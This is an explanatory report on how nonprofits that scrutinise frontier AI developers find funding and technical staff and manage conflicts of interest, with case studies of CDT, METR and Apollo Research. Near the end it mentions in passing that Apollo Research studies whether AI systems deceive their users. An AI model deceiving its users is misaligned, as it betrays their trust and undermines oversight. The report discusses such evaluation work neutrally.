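# How civil-society groups that scrutinise AI developers find staff, expertise and lasting funding

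## What these groups do and what they need

A handful of companies build the most capable general AI models. People in the field call them frontier AI developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Regulators watch them to some degree. So does a loose collection of nonprofit organisations, which try to find out what the models can do and whether the companies keep their word, and which press for laws where they think good intentions will not be enough. Such organisations belong neither to government nor to business, and the usual name for that whole territory is civil society. The ones that scrutinise AI companies come in roughly four kinds:

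- Third-party evaluators test a developer's models, or review its safety practices, from outside the company. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own.
- Watchdog groups monitor companies or governments and publish what they find. The Midas Project compares AI companies' public promises with their conduct.
- Policy institutes and digital-rights groups work on the law itself: they analyse bills, answer official consultations and sometimes go to court. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in Washington, is one of the older ones.
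- Campaign groups recruit supporters and lobby legislators directly. Encode, which began as a student organisation, does this for AI laws in the United States.

In practice these kinds of group overlap, since evaluators brief legislators and some digital-rights groups run their own technical tests. It is more useful to distinguish them by whom they need to hire. An evaluator depends above all on technical capacity, meaning the staff, tools, computing power and access it needs to test or understand AI systems. Its key employees are technologists, such as engineers, data analysts and security researchers. A campaign group depends more on policy capacity, meaning the staff, knowledge and contacts it needs to influence laws, standards and their enforcement.

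Regulators have acted on civil-society research into nudified images of women and children on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and into gender bias in Facebook's job advertising. The European AI & Society Fund cites both cases in *Closing the expertise gap* and says too few European groups have the skills to do more of this research.

### Who could pay

Scrutiny of this sort has no natural customer. If an evaluator shows that a model helps people write malicious software and the developer fixes it, everyone who might have been attacked benefits, whether or not they paid the evaluator, so the evaluator can't charge them for it. The only party with both plenty of money and a direct interest in the result is the developer being examined.

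Letting the party under evaluation pay has a bad precedent. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency went to another, and securities that rested on risky mortgages ended up with the top rating. They see the same structure in AI, where developers mostly pick their evaluators and set the terms. They want legislators to make AI companies pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator to choose the evaluators and pay them from it. The American board that oversees company auditors is already funded by compulsory fees, and drug makers have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992. The four authors work for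 evaluation bodies and might well gain from such a fund, so the details of their proposal deserve checking, though their interest doesn't change the history of the rating agencies.

Nobody has set up the fund yet. Illinois took a partial step in July 2026 with a law that requires large frontier developers to have a yearly audit from 2028 by auditors who are financially independent of them. California's September 2026 law lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to use designated evaluators. Even a generous levy would pay only for evaluators. A legislature seems unlikely to make OpenAI fund an independent watchdog, let alone a campaign against OpenAI. Watchdogs and campaigners depend on donations, mostly from foundations and wealthy people.

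### What a million dollars buys

The terms attached to gifts can matter as much as the amounts. Suppose, using invented round figures, that a watchdog group has an income of $1 million a year. Its director, bookkeeping, rent, insurance and legal advice are a fixed cost of $300,000. A technologist costs $325,000, including $75,000 for computing power and the use of AI models. A policy analyst costs $150,000, including travel. The remaining $700,000 can pay for two technologists and no analyst, one technologist and two analysts, or four analysts and no one who can read code.

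All of this assumes unrestricted grants, which a group may spend on anything within its mission (donors also call them general or core support). A restricted grant pays only for a named project. Suppose that $800,000 of the million is for a study of chatbots in schools, and that the donor lets the group keep a tenth of it for running costs. That $80,000 and the other $200,000 leave the group $20,000 short of its $300,000 in fixed costs, with nothing for work it chooses itself. It can still hire two technologists with the project money, but if a developer releases a worrying model, the grant does not allow either of them to work on it. For this reason, groups around the world ask for flexible core funding that lasts several years and covers institutional costs, as Capacity4dev's *What civil society wants and what donors and governments should do* records.

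A commitment is money that a donor has promised, often over several years, as distinct from money received or spent. A foundation that announces $3 million for the invented group over three years has given it $1 million this year. If the second instalment depends on a review, the group cannot honestly offer an engineer more than a twelve-month post, and an engineer with a standing offer from a developer will take that into account. An organisation in Algeria that had only annual project grants described its stability as "only ever twelve months deep" (Sih, Abruzzini and Wieczorek, 2026, *Diversifying funding was supposed to protect civil society*).

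Several foundations can also pay into one pooled fund, which makes grants under a single strategy. Suppose five foundations do this instead of each giving the invented group $200,000. The group then writes one application and one report instead of five of each. If each set of paperwork takes three weeks, the group saves twelve weeks of work a year, close to a quarter of a full-time post. But the five donors now make one decision, so the group could lose all of this funding at once if the fund changes its strategy.

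That risk depends on donor concentration, the share of a group's income (or a whole field's) that comes from its largest donor. If one donor supplies $700,000 of the million, concentration is 70 percent, and losing that donor leaves the group with only enough to pay its director and rent. If ten donors give $100,000 each, losing one removes less money than it takes to employ an analyst. This is why groups are usually advised to diversify their funding.

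The evidence that diversifying works is less comforting. Sih and colleagues report a survey from August and September 2026 with 195 responses from more than 68 countries. Three-quarters of the organisations had less money than at any point in the past decade. Mid-sized, locally rooted groups were hit hardest, although they had the most diversified funding. Of these groups, 90 percent reported cuts, and 77 percent lost staff or reduced programmes. The respondents came from the surveyors' own networks, and the survey does not show that having many donors did any harm. A simpler explanation is that many donors cut funding at the same time. In 2025, 26 of the 34 members of the rich countries' main aid committee cut their aid. Having many donors gives a group little protection if they all leave in the same year, which could also happen with donors whose wealth depends on the same few share prices.

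### Four kinds of dependence

Money is the most obvious way for a scrutinised company to gain influence over a group. Financial independence, in the strict sense, means having no income that the company, or someone with a stake in it, could withdraw. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) judge how much control evaluators have over their resources by who can take those resources away. They treat a philanthropic grant as belonging to the evaluator for as long as it runs, and a company's credits for computing or model use as only partly the evaluator's, because the company can take them back. That seems right during the grant, but it leaves out renewal, when the donor is as free to end the funding as the company was to withdraw its credits.

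A group that takes no money from AI companies can still depend on them for access to their models, data or staff. Developers have withheld details of their models from evaluators and demanded very quick results, according to Kalkar and colleagues. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with privileges like those of employees. This should help evaluators get the details they need, but disputes over publishing findings have already begun. One remedy, set out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), is to agree the evaluator's rights of access before a review starts, so that the developer cannot narrow them once the evaluator has found something worth following up.

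Access and resources affected how independent teams were in the twelve well-documented African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied. No team that designed its own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind them reached more than partial independence, though the sample is small.

Personal ties are harder to address in a contract. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the staff of the companies, and people share employers, friends and sometimes houses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts hold equity in frontier developers. As a compromise, it recommends that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that the rest of the team need only disclose theirs. A stricter rule would shrink an already small pool. The problem is worse for nonprofits, because the recruit who knows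 most about where to look is often a former company engineer.

The last kind is a shared outlook with donors, which needs no pressure. A foundation that worries mainly about AI-assisted bioweapons will fund groups that share that worry. A group that worries about welfare algorithms keeps its view but doesn't get the grant, and after ten years the field looks as though everyone had agreed. Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) describes how the community most concerned with extreme risks from AI built up common ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sums up the danger described in that study as a monoculture, in which close-knit people share a vocabulary and have considerable influence on policy, but few outsiders are placed to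 catch their mistakes.

### The argument about capture

Critics of the industry made a version of this case about universities before most of today's AI watchdogs existed. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies with tobacco companies, whose research council spent more than $130 million on outside science, mostly on questions other than the health effects of smoking. They also checked the published CVs of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. Of the 33 who had written on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58 percent) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company, and 32 had some financial tie, counting doctoral funding and past jobs. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argued that the problem goes beyond grants. Modern AI depends on data and computing power that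 a few companies own, so academics who want to study it need the companies' goodwill, much as American scientists in the Cold War needed the military's. Whittaker also argued that the companies fund and promote their weakest critics.

The reply is that funding does not prove bias, and Abdalla and Abdalla concede much of this. They do not claim that companies intend to steer anyone, or that a doctoral grant changes a professor's views ten years later, and they warn against generalising from four elite universities. Their tables also show that 48 of the 83 AI researchers whose funding they could trace had taken company money. That is 58 percent, the same share as among the ethicists, so there is no sign that companies sought out ethicists in particular. Nobody compared what funded and unfunded researchers wrote, so one can only guess what the funded researchers would have published without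 the money.

The argument from selection still holds. A company that funds some questions and not others shapes a field without corrupting any researcher, and peer review will not catch this because reviewers judge only the papers that exist. Peer review did not prevent it in tobacco research. Bak-Coleman (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argues that existing safeguards need strengthening and that research on technology needs some entirely new ones. Watchdogs also have a practical reason to care who funds them, since a company that dislikes their findings will look up their funders, whether or not the money influenced the work. When the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability published work critical of Google's ties to academics, Google responded that Oracle, a rival, funded the nonprofit.

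### Where most groups stand

Most civil-society groups don't do enough work on AI to face these dilemmas. CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of such groups, surveyed its members about AI, received 293 responses and interviewed seven experts. In its report, *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, only 17 percent of respondents, about fifty organisations, say they try to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work. The sample was not random, and members who care about AI were probably more likely to respond, so the share among all civil-society groups may well be lower.

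The main obstacles were money and skilled staff, which respondents described as a single problem because a group without money cannot hire skilled people. Many also complained of secrecy, with 45 percent saying that organisations using AI systems do not reveal when and how they use them, and 38 percent that developers do not explain how the systems work. A Ugandan group could not afford to attend the meetings where officials discuss AI rules. A disability-rights group in Pakistan said most available grants are restricted to direct programme delivery. A Nigerian respondent said that without local experts who can audit a facial-recognition system, "we cannot credibly challenge powerful deployers". CIVICUS recommends money for hiring technical experts, mentoring by more technical organisations, and shared toolkits in many languages.

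Some groups need funding as well as skills. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, who works on India, told CIVICUS that funders are generous to people who want to set up an AI safety institute or help a government write regulations. But when researchers ask whether policing or welfare services need AI in the first place, she said, "there is no money for that research."

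## The Center for Democracy and Technology: making room for technologists in an advocacy group

Many of the groups that CIVICUS surveyed cannot afford to hire a technologist. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which works on technology policy in the United States and Europe, has employed technologists for more than twenty years. In 2001 it hired John Morris, a lawyer and technologist, to lead a project on internet standards, the shared technical rules that let different networks and programs work together. By 2020, its problem was that too few of its decisions drew on its technologists' knowledge.

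That year CDT set out to redesign the post of chief technology officer. As Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers (2025) explain in *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community*, the post had developed without much planning over almost two decades of work among internet engineers. CDT now wanted its CTO to regularly take part in policy debates as well as the design of global standards, and to explain privacy and security problems to decision-makers in plain terms.

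The redesign also raised questions about CDT's other technologists, most of whom worked in a separate team. CDT concluded that this isolated them from the rest of its work, and moved them into the teams that work on particular issues.

An invented case shows why this might matter. A legislature is considering a bill on software that ranks job applicants. In a group with a separate technical team, the policy analysts agree to demand that companies publish the source code, then send their draft to a technologist, who corrects two technical terms. If the technologist had been at the first meeting, they could have pointed out that source code reveals little about a system that learned its behaviour from data. The group might then have asked for the right to test the system with made-up applicants.

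However, technologists spread across issue teams may have no colleague nearby who understands their work and can check their code or take over when they are ill. Knodel and colleagues give no figures on whether CDT's technologists stayed longer after the change or whether its policy work improved, so the case for the new structure rests on what CDT's staff and their peers elsewhere think of it.

### What other groups told CDT

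CDT's staff began the study because they suspected that other groups had the same trouble. In May and June 2021 Knodel interviewed eleven people online for 45 to 60 minutes each, starting with CDT's contacts and then moving to people they suggested. Eight were in the United States and the others in Mexico, France and the Netherlands. All had at least ten years' experience. In August 2023 CDT held a private online roundtable, where twenty leading people in the field discussed a draft of the paper. Eight of them had been interviewed, so the study seems to draw on 23 people in all.

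The interviewees mostly agreed with CDT's approach to the technologist's role. A lawyer with more than thirty years in internet policy worried that organisations notice the overlap between policy and technology and then set up a separate department for it. The lawyer wanted a technologist in every office that works on policy touching technology, and a policy specialist in every team that builds products. Knodel and colleagues conclude that technologists do better when leadership backs them and when they can identify problems themselves and help set strategy. One interviewee had used a top technical post to break up separate units across an organisation, which a junior engineer could hardly have done.

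Nobody could describe a normal career in the field. A digital-rights executive asked, "What do you study? Where do you go after?" and thought the lack of an answer put recruits off. Another interviewee said that people outside the field have no idea the job exists. Roundtable participants said the field has no agreed measures of success. That must make it hard to convince a board that a technologist deserves promotion.

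The interviewees also wanted contact with peers. A nonprofit executive said that isolation made it "incredibly difficult" to learn and grow. People asked for mentors, conferences and time to study during working hours, and expected to find most of these outside their own organisation. Peers in other groups would, in effect, replace the technical team that is lost when technologists are dispersed.

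A group that scrutinises AI companies can find it hard to get its work checked, because many of the people best able to do so are employees of those companies. The interviewees disagreed about whether such people belong in the community. One felt little in common with technologists who were "not doing the work for the same reasons", while another, a former corporate executive, regretted the lack of a route between nonprofits and technology companies.

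The paper acknowledges that its interviews included nobody who had tried to enter the field and failed, or who had joined briefly and left. That is a serious gap in a study of how to keep people. Those who stayed for ten years can say what helped them, but others may have had the same help and left anyway. CDT also funded the research and its own staff carried it out, so the finding that technologists should have more say is unsurprising. The interviews took place about a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer employers were competing for people who understand AI.

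Two other studies support these findings. *#MoreThanCode* (Costanza-Chock, Wagoner and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews and focus groups with 188 people, mostly in the United States, who use technology for social causes. Of these, 29 percent had difficulty finding a community, and 22 percent complained that technology was poorly integrated with their organisation's main work. *Beyond Big Tech* (Chambers, 2025) reports on 23 interviews from 2024 with people who had used technical skills for advocacy groups, in fields such as housing, elections and reproductive rights. Some had been the only technologist in their organisation.

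The two recent studies are not independent, since Chambers wrote one and co-wrote the other. Three of the 23 people were already acquaintances or colleagues of Chambers, and 19 still worked in civil society, so this group also includes few people who had left.

### How a hire goes wrong

Knodel and colleagues draw on earlier reports to identify four recurring problems when civil-society groups hire technologists. Nobody is sure where the person fits, the job is too broad or too narrow, few candidates know both technology and policy, and money is short. Each problem can lead to a bad hire or a resignation, and groups can prevent some of these outcomes by designing the job carefully.

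Uncertainty about how a technologist will fit in often begins before a group advertises the job. Many of the people in *#MoreThanCode* were self-taught, and groups created their jobs to meet one particular need. Once that need has passed, the technologist may have no obvious manager or next task. Groups without technical staff also find it hard to judge candidates, as a data engineer told Chambers. So some ask for a computer science degree, although a few of those who spoke to Costanza-Chock and colleagues said the work needs other skills. A group can easily hire an excellent programmer when it needed someone to read a technical standard and explain it to a legislator.

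To avoid this, a group can settle before it advertises which of its decisions the technologist should influence and who the technologist's manager will be. It can then ask for the skills those decisions require, and borrow an engineer from another group for the interviews. After interviewing sixty people in the field, Freedman Consulting proposed in *A Pivotal Moment* (2016) that foundations create template job descriptions. Templates help with the wording, but a group still has to decide what it wants a technologist for.

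The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts is an example of a good fit. It had run a data project since 2015. In March 2020 it joined a lawsuit to reduce the number of people in the state's prisons and jails during the pandemic, and the court ordered daily reports on populations, tests, infections and releases. More than a dozen spreadsheets arrived each day, and many of the people involved in the case could not interpret them. The group already had staff who could, which saved it months of recruiting. They turned the spreadsheets into a public dashboard, which journalists, public defenders and prisoners' families used. The staff maintained the dashboard until June 2021, and Chambers credits it with helping to bring about a second petition to the court.

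A job that is too broad wears people out. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn groups against expecting one technologist to do everything from office IT support to design and programming. The pace of campaigning makes this worse, because writing software takes long stretches of concentration and campaigners drop everything when news breaks. One advocate, who learned to code in mid-career and admitted to having had little sympathy for engineers before that, guessed in conversation with Chambers that 99 percent of engineers do badly under such conditions. Enthusiasm for AI now brings further requests, and a data engineer described constantly having to explain why the group couldn't "just throw AI at it". People in these jobs also worry that their skills are getting out of date, because they have nobody to learn from.

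Technologists also leave when their jobs are narrow. If colleagues consult them only to check technical facts, they have no influence on what the group does and may feel like "an appendage", as a senior civil-rights advocate put it to Chambers.

To keep the technologist's job manageable, a group can have consultants or technology cooperatives look after its laptops and website, as many small groups already do. The director can also keep certain days free of interruptions for the technologist, except in real emergencies. The technologist should attend the meeting where the group chooses its priorities, which is the purpose of CDT's reform. But smaller groups should be careful about copying CDT's redesigned post, because its holder takes part in policy debates, helps design global standards and advises decision-makers, which would be three jobs for a group's only technologist.

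Few people know both technology and policy, a shortage that Freedman Consulting's report discussed under the heading "Searching for Unicorns". After the American election of 2016, many technologists offered to help nonprofits, but most had no policy experience, as the technology director of a civil-rights group recalled in the T4SJ Project's *Key Interview Takeaways*. A group that insists on both kinds of knowledge may leave the post empty for a year. If it hires an engineer and never explains how a bill becomes law, the engineer may give correct advice too late to affect the vote. It is safer to advertise for one kind of knowledge, pair the recruit with a colleague who has the other, and set aside time for them to teach each other.

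Participants in CDT's roundtable disagreed about whether to start with organisers or engineers. One interviewee had repeated a saying that it is easier to teach an organiser about technology than "to put a heart into an engineer". Some agreed, arguing that engineers in charge of projects on immigration or refugees can do serious harm. Others found the saying inaccurate and insulting.

The answer probably depends on the work. A tenants' group that opposes automated screening needs someone who understands eviction and can learn what the software does. A civil-rights advocate told Chambers that campaigners already understand 99 percent of issues like this one. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes years of technical training, which an organiser will not pick up on the job. Groups that want people to translate between engineers and everyone else might also recruit from international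 development. Vota (2026), in *Surprise! You Are an Advocacy Technologist in Domestic US NGOs*, writes that the role Chambers describes will be familiar to anyone who has spent a decade on digital programmes in that field.

Lack of money makes it hard for advocacy groups to hire technologists and to keep them. A group that works on housing or voting rights has to take a technologist's salary from that work, and its leaders may not see why they should. Once hired, the technologist may leave for a higher salary. Freedman Consulting cites a 2013 survey in which more than half of nonprofits said that competing on pay made it hard to keep staff, and 32 percent called it their greatest difficulty. In 2014 the average American technology worker earned about $100,000, twice the private-sector average, and AI developers now offer their researchers far more.

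Job design cannot close such a gap, but people leave for other reasons too. The MacArthur Foundation's summary of Freedman Consulting's *A Future of Failure?* (2013) lists pay alongside a cultural aversion to innovation and a belief that one can't do groundbreaking work in government or civil society. A group can counter that belief by letting its technologists publish original research under their own names. It can also teach them management. A digital security researcher in *#MoreThanCode* did technical work for a boss who, in exchange, taught them to write grant proposals, draw up budgets and manage people. The researcher credited this arrangement with making it possible to survive in the field. Such lessons cost little and help prepare technologists for the senior posts that CDT's interviewees thought so important.

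The list of four leaves out the most common complaint in *#MoreThanCode*. Half the participants described discrimination or other structural barriers, with a third naming racism and a third sexism. Women said colleagues questioned or ignored their technical judgement. The researchers deliberately sought out people from marginalised groups, so these shares do not describe the whole field. But eight of CDT's eleven interviewees were men, and CDT links the narrow range of people it found to who wins promotion and who stays. A study of people who had left might well have added discrimination to the list.

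### Programmes that train and place technologists

Foundations have mostly responded to the shortage by trying to produce more candidates. In February 2016 the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla foundations announced $18 million for what they called public interest technology. Many of the people this term describes have not adopted it. Only 18 of the 96 people Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked identified with it.

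Only $1.25 million of the sum was money the partners had agreed on together, according to Open Society Foundations' *Five Major Foundations Announce Groundbreaking Plans to Develop Public Interest Technologists*. The other $17 million consisted of grants they had made separately while exploring the field. The joint money went out in five grants of $250,000, to recipients including a research network at Harvard, Code for America and the Media Democracy Fund, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Seek a More Web-Savvy Nonprofit World* (2016). Some of it paid for fellowships in journalism, science and public policy, but the initiative had no common placement scheme or standard term. The announcement set no target for the number of people to train or place, so the initiative's results can't be measured against one.

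In 2019, New America, a Washington think tank, and the Ford and Hewlett foundations launched a larger effort, the Public Interest Technology University Network, with 21 colleges and universities. It had 48 members by July 2022. Knodel and colleagues give 64 members for 2023 but 63 for 2024, so the exact number is uncertain. By mid-2022 the network had received $18 million (separate from the 2016 sum of the same size) from funders that included Ford, Hewlett, Schmidt Futures and the Mastercard Impact Fund, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Funders Set Out to Advance Public Interest Technology*.

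The network's money goes to universities for research, teaching and career programmes. In November 2020, New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost* (2020) announced 25 grants worth nearly $4 million. Whether students work in a civil-society group depends on how each university uses its share. Some members arrange placements themselves. The Ford Foundation's *Higher education, philanthropy and public policy sectors unite in new push* describes how Berkeley provided about 100 fellowships connecting graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with local organisations and city partners, and set up a clinic that assesses nonprofits' cybersecurity.

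There is little evidence on the network's graduates. One of Chambers's interviewees had completed a master's-level course combining public policy and data science, the kind the network exists to encourage, and said it had done little to prepare them for the job.

The Open Web Fellows programme, run by the Ford Foundation and Mozilla, placed technologists with civil-society organisations around the world for ten months. Two of its fellows, Berhan Taye and Maya Wagoner, co-wrote the report *#MoreThanCode*. *#MoreThanCode* criticises the "one-year parachute model", in which an outsider arrives with technical skills, builds something and leaves. It urges funders to pay for fellowships for people who already work in the groups or who come from the communities concerned. These people know the issue and are more likely to be there the following year, though they need longer to learn the technical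 side.

Some groups run their own fellowships, which gives them more control over the work. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group in Washington, has had a recurring fellowship in communications justice, and its 2018 fellow worked on broadband access in marginalised rural communities.

The most important programmes for AI are newer. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, pays people with technical backgrounds to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. MATS trains researchers in AI safety by pairing them with experienced mentors for about three months, mainly in Berkeley and London, and some stay several months longer. Both programmes have received much of their funding from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

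MATS reports that about four in five of its former participants work on AI safety. That includes safety teams at the frontier AI developers as well as nonprofits, so the figure doesn't show how many joined a group that scrutinises those developers. Horizon places its fellows in government or policy institutes, and their next job offer will often come from the same kind of employer.

### Who gets the trainees

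The main complaint about fellowships is that donors pay to train people for the public interest, and a company or government department then employs them. According to official figures that Chambers cites, 79 percent of American graduates in computer and information science worked in computing or finance in 2022. Government competes for the rest, sometimes with the help of the same programmes. In 2024 the Biden administration announced $100 million for public interest technology, including new commitments to the university network. New America's *Executive Branch Announces $100M in New Funding for Public Interest Technology* quotes the stated aim, which was to give governments "access to diverse, expert, mission-oriented tech talent".

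Formal programmes also seem to supply few of the technologists whom advocacy groups employ. Only three of Chambers's 23 interviewees had come in through one. Among the participants in *#MoreThanCode*, by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 62 percent named a supportive individual as important to their path and 40 percent named conferences, against 18 percent for fellowships, internships and mentors. Both findings partly reflect timing, because many of these people had started work before the programmes existed. *#MoreThanCode* gives the same explanation for why so few of its participants had taken a specialised university course.

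Defenders of the programmes can reasonably argue that watchdog groups benefit when fellows move into government. A regulator without technical staff cannot follow up a group's technical findings, so a former fellow in the right office may help the group more than another employee would. People also come back, and two of CDT's most experienced interviewees had worked in both government and civil society. Chambers's three entrants had come through initiatives such as Code for America and Coding It Forward, which mostly bring technologists into government.

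The answer is weaker for companies. An employee can argue for safety from inside, but one of Chambers's interviewees described acquaintances at Facebook who said their job was to fight for child safety "and to lose". Former fellows who join an AI company must keep its information confidential and may own its shares, which limits what they can tell a watchdog and makes them awkward to recruit later.

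In either case, the programme's effect depends on what the trainees would have done without it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 fellows go on to work for groups that scrutinise AI companies. If only 2 would have done so anyway, the programme has added 18 people to a very small field, and the 80 who went elsewhere matter little. If 15 would have done so anyway, it has added only 5, and the donor has also paid for the early training of many company employees. A donor can't tell which is true from the number of alumni in "AI safety" or "the public interest", but could get a rough answer by comparing where fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection are working five years later.

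Even a well-run fellowship depends on a job being available afterwards. Some of the people Freedman Consulting interviewed in 2016 already thought public interest technology had too few jobs to hold together as a field, and training more candidates does not create more jobs. If a technologist's salary and benefits cost a group $250,000 a year, the $18 million that the university network had received by mid-2022 would have paid for about fourteen technologists for five years. Those jobs would not help the students the network reaches at dozens of universities, but they would give a small group of watchdogs staff who stay long enough to learn how legislatures work and could then teach the next recruit.

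A donor could also attach a post to each fellowship, paying the fellow's whole salary in the first year, two-thirds in the second and one-third in the third, on condition that the host group keeps the post. The poorest groups could not accept those terms and would need full funding for longer. The others would have to find about $83,000 in the second year, which would give them a good reason to decide what the job is for before the fellow arrives.

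## METR: competing with AI companies for researchers while refusing their money

METR, the California nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can finish on their own, has money for posts it cannot fill. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started the work in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. The centre's head, Paul Christiano, was another former OpenAI researcher, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. The team, then called ARC Evals, announced in September 2023 that it would leave the centre, and in December it became a separate nonprofit named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to METR's *Updates*.

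METR received its first large grant in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED, the conference organisation. The donors provided about $38 million for METR and RAND, an American research institute, to develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, about four times the Audacious grant. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubled this to an "annualized" $142 million and called it a large budget. That would be METR's annual budget only if donors promised as much again in the next six months and METR spent it all within the year. If the $71 million has to last three years, METR would have less than $24 million a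 year from it.

METR still had only about 35 employees when it made the announcement. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff.

### What a researcher costs

On its *Careers* page, METR promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", and in the summer of 2026 it advertised posts at up to $503,000 a year. A watchdog group with an annual income of $1 million would spend about half of it on one salary at that maximum. METR also matches pension contributions up to 8 percent of salary, gives 21 weeks of parental leave and pays applicants for work tests and a trial of about two days.

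Besides a salary, AI developers usually give their researchers shares, which a nonprofit cannot give, and they pay a few of them enormous signing bonuses. Observer's *Meta Didn't Win Top A.I. Talent With Cash Alone* (2026) repeats a 2025 claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered some OpenAI researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Someone on METR's highest advertised salary would need almost two hundred years to earn that. Altman was complaining about a rival, and hardly anyone gets such an offer, but such offers raise what everyone else in a small labour market can ask for.

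Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, told an interviewer that money is not all researchers care about. Wang said most of the people Meta hired would have done well financially where they were, and came for the computing power available to each researcher, the small teams and the willingness to back ambitious ideas. Wang has an obvious interest in saying this. If he is right, it only partly helps METR, which can offer a small team and important work but has nothing like Meta's computing power.

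Barnes thinks money is no longer the main obstacle. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with Business Insider, reports that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger, and that METR can raise the money for this but cannot find the people. Government bodies, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for more help than it could give. The summary appeared on 3 August, before METR announced the $71 million, though Barnes presumably already knew about most of it. On 17 September Business Standard still described the shortage of people as METR's most immediate concern.

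The figures support Barnes's claim at METR's present size. If all 35 employees earned the top advertised salary, which they surely don't, salaries would cost about $17.6 million a year, and the $71 million would cover them for four years. The money would not last long for a team "many times" larger. Salaries for 105 people at the same rate would use it up in about sixteen months, before METR had paid for computing power or security. In an earlier appeal, METR had told potential donors that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. Both statements can be true at different sizes, since METR would soon have a funding problem again if it solved its hiring problem.

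METR told its donors that between March and June 2026 it had hired researchers from top doctoral programmes, turned some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time employees, and recruited an experienced chief operating officer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits "strong interest from candidates" as well as donors' generosity. So the shortage seems to be of people who pass METR's tests, and METR could hire faster by lowering its standards. That would be unwise, because companies have good reason to look for flaws in its findings.

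Some recruits come from the developers. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records the hiring of an economist from OpenAI, and other staff have worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But METR's salaries must also attract people from other nonprofits, most of which could not pay close to $503,000. Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's 25 technical staff, was previously known for work at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. A move like that may give a good researcher better access, but it doesn't add anyone to the field. The $71 million in donations will have increased the number of people scrutinising AI companies only to the extent that METR recruits from those companies or trains people who would otherwise have joined them.

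### The money METR refuses

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it could have charged developers for testing their models and used the fees to pay its researchers. Most of its money comes from donations, and a small amount comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the European Union body that oversees the makers of general AI models. Its named donors include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Others gave on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

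METR also publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, in which it promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Protos reports that METR also says in the policy that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

METR was once open to gifts from AI developers' employees, provided the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees" (*Why donate?*). The refusal is fairly recent, since METR still held the old position after pay at AI companies had begun to climb steeply. El Destape reported the refusal on 15 September 2026, one day after the loudest attack on METR's funding, so METR probably adopted it before the row.

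The new rule is expensive because METR must turn away natural donors. Employees of AI companies have become rich, and many worry about what they are building. More than 1,300 signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be developing faster than humans can control it, according to 金融界. The rule does not cover former employees, who may still own shares, or outside investors, so METR can still receive money from people who gain when a developer does well.

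METR does accept free use of the companies' models, for evaluations, research and engineering. Developers charge for this use by the token, a small unit of text, and METR describes the free tokens it receives as "significant". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are worth cash, since they are the main product these companies sell, and guesses that METR's would sell for many millions of dollars.

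That objection is stronger for some uses than for others. An evaluator has to use a model to test it, so free access for that purpose isn't payment. But when a METR engineer writes ordinary software with free tokens, METR saves money it would otherwise spend, and the developer can stop the supply. METR could pay the market price for everything except evaluations of the model in question. With $71 million in commitments, it could probably afford this, and it would have a much simpler rule to defend.

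### Apollo Research and AVERI

Apollo Research, an evaluator known for studying whether AI systems deceive their users, charges the companies for its work. It generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. Outside the evaluation contract, it also refuses grants and investment from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in work on that company.

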